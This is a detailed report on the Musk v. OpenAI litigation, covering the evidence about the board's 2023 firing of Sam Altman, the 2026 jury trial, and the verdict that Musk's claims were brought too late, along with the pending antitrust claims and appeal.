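Sutskever had written a similar memo about Brockman. His lawyers had a copy but had not produced it, saying Musk's side had never asked for it. They also told him not to say what his shares in OpenAI were worth. In October 2025 Hixson ordered him to produce the memo and testify again about his stake. MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025) wrongly describes the document as Brockman's own.

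Musk's lawyers argued that Sutskever's OpenAI shares might influence his testimony, and Hixson rejected Sutskever's claim that their value was private, according to The Logic's *Court in Musk suit orders Sutskever to disclose OpenAI stake*. Musk then asked for contempt proceedings. CTech reported that Hixson refused because his order had set no firm deadline, but that he gave Sutskever until 5 November to comply. On 31 October, Judge Gonzalez Rogers upheld the order to produce the memo and noted that the board had reviewed it before firing Altman, according to MLex (2025).

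Sutskever told the jury that his stake was worth about $7 billion. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. Both facts gave him reason to protect the company, which makes his criticism of Altman more credible. They also cast some doubt on his explanation for changing sides after the firing. He said he did so because he thought "OpenAI would be destroyed", and that he was not concerned about losing his shares. A text from Lightcap, described in *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026), suggests that his vested stake was worth about $4 billion at the time.

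### What the directors knew for themselves

The directors had grounds of their own. In her deposition, as Heath reported, McCauley agreed that six matters had contributed to the decision:

- Altman had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had told the directors that a safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.
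- He had not disclosed a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without review by the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft.
- He had not told the board before releasing ChatGPT in November 2022.
- He had claimed that McCauley said Toner should obviously leave the board.
- He had claimed that the legal department said GPT-4 Turbo did not need a safety review.

McCauley based the last item on screenshots. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports that she also relied on Sutskever for the fifth, because Altman had made that claim to him. But Altman had supposedly quoted her, so she could say from her own knowledge that the claim was false. The dispute followed an October 2023 article in which Toner criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate"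 for a director to publish this, and at one point he supported asking Toner to leave.

Toner raised three more complaints in her deposition. Altman sat on the board as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI, but had not disclosed that he owned its start-up fund. In April 2023 he proposed removing D'Angelo over a conflict of interest that Toner thought did not meet the board's agreed test. She suspected that his real objection was to D'Angelo's closer supervision. Altman also wanted to give several hundred thousand dollars to the political campaign of Will Hurd, a former director he expected to return to the board, but dropped the idea when the three independent directors objected.

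Jurors watched recorded testimony from Toner and McCauley in May 2026. Toner said the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). She confirmed Sutskever's account that he had first approached her. She said she had found out about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter but was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*). She had already said some of this on a podcast recorded in 2024. McCauley said Altman's conduct had produced a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*).

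Toner's evidence also supported Sutskever's criticism of the process. Field and Lopatto noted that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, had not looked at their personnel files and had not consulted Microsoft.

The former directors' evidence is compatible with WilmerHale's published conclusion, since conduct that does not require a board to dismiss someone may still justify dismissal. McCauley doubted whether Taylor could be impartial towards Altman. Altman had proposed him as a director before the crisis, and she recalled Taylor saying that the two had known each other for a long time. Sutskever had no reason to doubt Taylor or Summers, but said he was too removed from the review to judge it. Shivon Zilis, a former director and the mother of some of Musk's children, complained at the trial that the firm never told the public what had happened. Without a full report,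 outsiders cannot tell how WilmerHale dealt with the six incidents.

### Murati's evidence

Murati supplied the first-hand testimony that Sutskever's memo lacked. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her complaint that Altman said "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that a lawyer asked her whether Altman had been telling the truth when he said the legal team had cleared a model to skip the safety board, and she said he had not. She had compared his account with Kwon's and found they were "not the same thing", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. She also called the discrepancy a "misalignment", which allows for the possibility of a misunderstanding.

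Murati did not defend the firing. Her concerns about Altman were "completely management related", as quoted in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). She had put many of them to him in writing in September 2022. In November 2023 she wanted him back because OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and the board had not followed a process that people could trust. Sutskever, however, testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

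Murati's texts show how quickly she moved towards Altman. The two exchanged 78 messages over 14 hours, starting on the Sunday evening after the firing. She told him that she hoped Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could "help undo this", and her signature was first on the employees' letter demanding that the board resign. Toner said that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner also complained that Murati never told her staff how much she had influenced the decision to fire Altman.

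### The Anthropic merger talks

During the same weekend, the directors considered merging OpenAI with Anthropic, a competitor founded by former OpenAI employees. Sutskever said in his deposition that the proposal would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. He heard about it from Toner on a board call, but did not know whether she or Anthropic had made the first approach. The directors then spoke to Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited but raised practical obstacles that Sutskever could not identify. The talks ended almost at once.

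Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", and Toner as the most supportive. In a social media reply quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, Toner wrote that this part of his testimony was false, that she had not brought about the call, and that she disagreed with his recollection of the other directors' views. The institute also reported that Sutskever had identified her as the one who suggested the merger, but the transcript does not go that far.

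At the trial, Sutskever and Toner both gave milder versions. Sutskever said he was "not excited" about a merger. Toner testified that the board had also discussed making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, and that she had thought it "an option worth considering" among several difficult ones. The witnesses agree that the talks happened and failed quickly, but disagree about who started them and how much support they had. Questioned by Eddy, Sutskever confirmed that Toner once had links to the funder Open Philanthropy, and that Holden Karnofsky, who was associated with it, is married to Daniela Amodei. These links might suggest a motive, but they do not show that Toner made the approach.

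Sutskever also described a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. As he remembered it, Toner replied, in blunter terms, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Her answer was defensible in principle, because the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's mission and not to the company's survival, but it was a poor way to persuade people whose jobs were at stake. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was certain that these were not such circumstances.

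### Altman's and Nadella's answers

On 12 May 2026 Altman testified that the directors had told him only that he was not consistently candid, and had refused to explain further. He warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports that he regretted "the misunderstandings" with the board. He said he had never received money from the start-up fund and had held it temporarily for tax reasons, because he was the only executive without OpenAI shares. This does not explain why the directors had to discover his ownership for themselves.

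Molo spent much of the cross-examination on Altman's honesty. When he pointed out that business associates had called Altman a liar, Altman replied, "I have heard people say that," according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Altman called himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". After more than ten minutes of these questions, the judge told Molo to move on. Both sides returned to the subject in their closing arguments.

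Nadella supported Altman on one important point, saying he never received "a specific answer" about the reasons for the firing, according to the Financial Times' *Satya Nadella says the attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI*. He called the board's handling of it "amateur city" and suspected "jealousies", Courthouse News reported. Nadella was not neutral, since Microsoft was a defendant and OpenAI's main investor. But the texts support both men, because Murati told Altman that weekend that the directors had taken her through "all the reasons", and he still did not know what they were. The directors may have kept quiet partly to protect Murati and Sutskever, who had given them some of their best evidence.

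### The limits of the board's power

Firing Altman was legally easy because four of the six directors signed a document on 16 November and no shareholder could overrule them. But the directors could not make the employees stay. Microsoft offered staff jobs and the computers they needed, and Lightcap estimated that paying them for their OpenAI shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. The crisis also endangered a planned share sale at a valuation of about $86 billion, which gave employees a financial reason to want Altman back, in addition to any loyalty they felt.

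Nadella testified that he wanted to help the board "get control of their own employees", according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI*. His offer of jobs had the opposite effect, because it made the employees' threat to resign believable. Microsoft also had some influence over who would replace the directors. Nadella acknowledged opposing one candidate, Diane Greene, because she had worked for Google, according to Republic World's *'Amateur City'*.

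Better preparation might have helped. Sutskever had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", and the directors appointed Murati without making sure she would defend their decision. They might have kept more of the staff if they had questioned witnesses and published their reasons, but they worked in secret because Sutskever expected Altman to stop them if he found out. A longer investigation would have given Altman more time to do so. Even a well-prepared board would have had to persuade several hundred people to turn down Microsoft's offer. The OpenAI Foundation can now appoint and remove all of the company's directors, but that gives it no more power to keep the staff.

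## The 2026 trial, the verdict and the claims that remain

Only three of the 26 claims in Musk's November 2024 complaint reached a jury. Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed several and postponed the antitrust claims, and Musk dropped others.

| Claim | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Breach of an express contract | The judge dismissed it in May 2025 |
| Breach of an implied contract | The judge let it proceed in May 2025; Musk dropped it in October |
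| Racketeering | The judge dismissed it in August 2025 |
| Antitrust | The judge postponed it in April 2025 |
| Unjust enrichment and interference with contract, against Microsoft | The judge ruled for Microsoft in January 2026 |
| Fraud and constructive fraud | The judge let them proceed in January 2026; Musk dropped them in April |
| Breach of charitable trust, against Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation | Went to the jury |
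| Unjust enrichment, against the same three and OpenAI Group PBC | Went to the jury |
| Aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust, against Microsoft | Went to the jury |

The January 2026 rulings were on summary judgment, which decides a claim without trial when no material fact is in dispute. OpenAI and Microsoft had asked for it in October 2025, arguing that Musk gave his money without conditions, according to Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*. The judge sent all the remaining claims against OpenAI to trial but left Microsoft facing only one, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft fail to scuttle Musk's US claims over for-profit conversion* (2026).

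Musk dropped the fraud claims on 24 April, three days before jury selection. Fortune (2026) reported that he wanted to "streamline" the case. He no longer had to prove that anyone had lied, because people who run a charity can breach a trust without lying.

### Musk's standing and the terms of his gifts

In January Gonzalez Rogers had accepted that a person who creates a charitable trust may sue to enforce it. Musk's standing therefore depended on whether his gifts had created one. If they had not, he would have no right to challenge OpenAI's restructuring, as Fortune (2025) explained after the injunction ruling.

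Under the judge's instructions, the answer depended on whether Musk had donated for a specific purpose or for general use. Musk said his purpose was the safe, open-source development of AI for humanity's benefit and not for anyone's enrichment. OpenAI said he had simply supported the organisation.

Musk's specific purpose in giving closely resembled OpenAI's whole purpose, which made his case harder. In January the judge had described his two conditions, open source and nonprofit status, as "consistent with OpenAI's charter and mission", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. The resemblance makes it easier to believe that he gave for those reasons, but a donor who pays a charity to do what it already exists to do looks much like a general supporter.

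During the trial Musk proposed a California statute on charitable fundraising as another basis for a trust. He argued that OpenAI and Altman had "solicited" donations from him after founding the nonprofit, and that the statute let him sue because the charity had misused them. OpenAI answered that the statute created no trust and that the jury should not hear the theory, according to MLex's *Musk, OpenAI file trial briefs on key charitable trust dispute* (2026). The argument might have spared Musk from proving that he had attached conditions to his donations himself. However, he was an unusual person to describe as the target of the charity's fundraising, because he had co-chaired it and had pressed his co-founders to announce a larger funding commitment.

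### What Musk asked for

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million and sought up to $134 billion. He could seek far more than he gave because he asked for disgorgement, which requires a defendant to hand over wrongful gains regardless of how much the plaintiff lost. His damages expert, C. Paul Wazzan, traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

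The $134 billion figure was the top of a wide range, which devtake gives as $78.8 billion to $135 billion, to come from OpenAI and Microsoft together. The difference between 134 and 135 is probably rounding. Attributing so much to Musk's gifts is hard to justify, because he supplied less than a third of the donations OpenAI received up to 2020, and OpenAI became valuable after he had left, using Microsoft's computers and money.

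On 7 April 2026, less than three weeks before the trial, Musk changed his request so that any award would go to the OpenAI nonprofit. He also asked the judge to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, undo the restructuring and restore OpenAI as a nonprofit research organisation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026). Altman would have to give the nonprofit "all equity and other personal financial benefits", according to the filing quoted in Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*.

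The change addressed the suspicion that Musk wanted the charity's money for himself, which California's attorney general had raised a year earlier. But Musk would still have gained, because OpenAI, a competitor of xAI, would have lost its leaders and corporate structure. The Foundation would also have borne some of the cost of any money the company paid it, because it owns about a quarter of OpenAI Group PBC.

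OpenAI protested that the late change raised many new issues and meant there was "no case left to try". *'Constantly Shifting'* (Atkins, 2026) reported that on 17 April Gonzalez Rogers criticised both sides for "constantly shifting" positions and doubted that she had the authority to grant what Musk wanted.

In March 2026, the judge wrote in *Pretrial Order No. 1* (US District Court for the Northern District of California) that she would not split the trial. She reversed that decision in April, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. An advisory jury would consider liability, though the judge could adopt or reject its verdict, and she alone would decide on remedies.

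### The trial

Jury selection began on 27 April. Six women and three men then heard eleven days of testimony from more than 20 witnesses. Musk and OpenAI each had 24 hours to present their cases, and Microsoft had eight.

Musk's lawyer Steven Molo compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. As the comparison implied, Musk no longer objected to the existence of a for-profit arm, only to one that had outgrown the charity. He said the decisive change came with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which gave Microsoft valuable rights to OpenAI's technology and a larger share of its profits. His side also pointed to insiders' stakes, including Brockman's, worth about $30 billion, and to OpenAI's contracts with companies in which Altman and Brockman had invested.

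OpenAI's lawyers replied that the mission needed billions of dollars that donors would never give. They said Musk had known this, had wanted a for-profit company under his own control, and sued because he was now a competitor. They also argued that it was hard to say anyone had stolen the Foundation when it was worth about $200 billion.

William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, described his own victory in The American Lawyer's *Savitt & Eddy* (2026). He said that only Musk testified that false promises were made about OpenAI's structure, and that every other witness on the point contradicted Musk, including those Musk had called. Brockman's notes from 2017 give Musk some support because they show that Brockman worried about misleading him, but they do not record a promise.

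To hold Microsoft liable, the jury had to find that the company actually knew of a breach and substantially helped to bring it about. Microsoft's lawyers said that nobody had told the company of any conditions on Musk's gifts and that its checks before investing had found none.

Each side spent much of its time attacking the other's witnesses. Molo used the evidence about Altman's firing to question his honesty. The jury also heard that Musk had called an OpenAI safety researcher a "jackass" at a staff meeting after the researcher warned him that racing to build AGI could be unsafe. This weakened Musk's claim that he was the founder who cared most about safety, though it was irrelevant to the terms of his gifts.

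Gonzalez Rogers kept the risk of human extinction almost entirely out of the trial. According to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*, she would not let Stuart Russell, a leading AI safety researcher, tell the jury that AGI might wipe out humanity, or use the word "extinction", because she thought it would be prejudicial. The founders set up OpenAI partly because they feared such risks, so the subject was relevant to Musk's purpose in giving. But Russell could not have helped the jurors decide whether that purpose bound OpenAI or when Musk learned of a breach, and the subject could easily have distracted them from both questions.

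### The limitations defence

OpenAI argued twice before the trial that Musk had missed the deadline for suing, known as the statute of limitations. Both times Gonzalez Rogers found that the facts were in dispute and left them to a jury. Piedmont Exedra's *In the hands of humans* (2026) gives the following limitation periods from her jury instructions.

| Claim | Date Musk sued | Period | Cutoff |
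|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | 5 August 2024 | 3 years | 5 August 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | 5 August 2024 | 2 years | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting, against Microsoft | 14 November 2024 | 3 years | 14 November 2021 |

If Musk knew or should have known before the cutoff that he had a claim, he sued too late. Press accounts disagree about the cutoff for unjust enrichment. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) gives August 2021 for every claim against the OpenAI defendants, but FindLaw reports a two-year period for unjust enrichment, which supports a later cutoff.

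Musk had learned most of what he knew about OpenAI's commercial plans before any of these dates, between the 2017 talks and the 2019 launch of the capped-profit arm. He told the jury that he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit company and would not give him a fair share of it.

Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, repeatedly cited a September 2020 post in which Musk wrote that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. He ended his closing argument by telling the jury, "Just remember the tweet." Musk had published it almost 14 months before the cutoff for the claim against Microsoft.

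Musk answered that he could not have sued over a breach that had not yet happened. He said Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 had not troubled him, and Molo called the 2023 deal a "horse of a different color". Musk testified that he realised only in 2022 that OpenAI was operating as a for-profit business, after learning that it was valued at $20 billion. That was barely late enough for the unjust enrichment claim. He complained to Altman in October 2022, about two months after the cutoff. But if he had realised it in the first half of the year, the claim was late by his own account.

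Musk had two good points. Altman had apparently never told him how much of the nonprofit had moved into the new company, and the 2023 Microsoft deal was far larger than the earlier ones. Daily Journal reports that Musk also blamed the deal for removing the caps on investors' profits. That is doubtful, because the deal initially capped Microsoft's share at $60 billion, and OpenAI did not abolish the caps until its 2025 restructuring.

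OpenAI argued that it had done nothing wrong, and that even if having a commercial arm breached a trust, Musk had known about the arm since 2019 and should have recognised the breach years earlier. Musk's case was harder to argue because his best documents about his co-founders' intentions came from 2017, and the more he relied on them to show a long deception, the earlier the wrong appeared to have begun.

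### The verdict

The jury began deliberating on the morning of 18 May and returned a unanimous verdict in less than two hours. Meanwhile, the judge had started the remedies phase without the jurors, and Wazzan had been testifying for about an hour when the clerk interrupted him.

The jurors answered two of the eight questions on the verdict form, finding that Musk had brought both the charitable trust claim and the unjust enrichment claim too late. Following the form's instructions, they skipped the rest, according to Chakraborty's *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*. The claim against Microsoft failed because the claim it depended on had failed. Daily Journal reports that the jury also found this claim late, but the jurors never reached it, so they did not decide whether the 2020 post gave Microsoft a separate defence.

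Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict immediately and dismissed the claims as untimely. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding" (Michigan Public, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that she would also rule in writing.

The jurors did not decide whether Musk's gifts had created a trust, whether anyone had breached it, or whether the defendants had enriched themselves unjustly. They also left open two other defences, laches (the argument that Musk's unreasonable delay had harmed the defendants) and unclean hands (the argument that he had behaved too badly to deserve a remedy, partly by trying to hire away OpenAI's staff for a rival business).

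Savitt overstated the verdict when he told reporters that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "stories, not facts". The jurors could have believed that OpenAI had betrayed its mission and still reached the same verdict, as long as they thought Musk had known it by August 2021. They may well have disbelieved him about when he learned of the change, though, and the defence used much of the same evidence to argue both timing and the merits.

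### The antitrust claims

Musk's amended complaint of November 2024 added Microsoft and several other defendants, including Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and Dee Templeton, a Microsoft executive. It also added antitrust claims, which the trial did not cover.

One claim concerned an interlocking directorate, in which one person, or one company's agents, sit on the boards of two competitors. US antitrust law restricts the practice because shared directors could pass on secrets or discourage competition. Hoffman sat on Microsoft's board and, until 2023, on OpenAI's. Templeton joined OpenAI's board as a non-voting member after Altman's firing and left some months later, when antitrust enforcers were voicing concern about such arrangements. At the hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers doubted that Templeton's lack of a vote made the arrangement harmless. The judge asked why Templeton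 would sit and listen if not to pass on what she heard, Fortune (2025) reported.

In a January 2025 statement, the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department took no side on the facts. But they argued that a director's resignation does not automatically end a claim of this kind, and that the law can also cover board observers.

Musk also alleged an investor boycott, saying that OpenAI had pressed investors in its 2024 funding round not to back competitors such as xAI. At the February hearing the judge called the claim of irreparable harm a "stretch" and described the case as "billionaires vs. billionaires", according to Fortune (2025). In March she refused to issue an injunction on either antitrust complaint. Hoffman and Templeton had already left OpenAI's board, so an order about them would have had little effect.

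On 4 April 2025 the judge postponed the antitrust claims indefinitely, without dismissing them, so that the charity dispute could go to trial quickly (Atkins, 2025, *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft*).

The trial may have made Musk's remaining antitrust claims harder to win. Witnesses spent three weeks describing how fiercely AI companies compete, and after the verdict the judge said that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, 2026, *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*). Musk would have to show that OpenAI and Microsoft harmed competition, and the growth of his own company, xAI, is evidence that they didn't.

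OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the remaining claims, and the request was still pending on 22 May. On 1 July, MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge had appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge in Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims, OpenAI's counterclaims over the takeover bid and every other claim without a final judgment.

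On 10 July, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk had also won an order that "could lead to" a hearing for his antitrust claims. They doubted the claims would succeed, given the judge's scepticism and Microsoft's defence at the trial. Their wording suggests that the order was a procedural step rather than a finding that the claims have merit. The two sides do not appear to have settled since.

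### The appeal

Musk announced on X that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. He called the verdict a "calendar technicality", according to The Decoder (2026). He does not appear to have filed a notice of appeal in this case, although The Decoder's headline describes him as already appealing. A party normally cannot appeal until the trial judge has resolved every claim in a case, and the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still open. By 22 May Musk had asked Gonzalez Rogers for permission to appeal early, and OpenAI had opposed the request.

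If Musk appeals, he will have to overcome the jury's finding about what he knew and when. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and Fortune reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. He would have a better chance if he could show that the judge misstated the law to the jury, for example on whether the 2023 deal could count as a new breach with its own deadline.

Musk's companies are also fighting OpenAI in two other cases. xAI lost a trade-secrets suit and filed a notice of appeal in July 2026 (MLex, *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026). In Texas, X and SpaceXAI settled their antitrust claims against Apple in September but are still suing OpenAI (Katz, *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims*, 2026).
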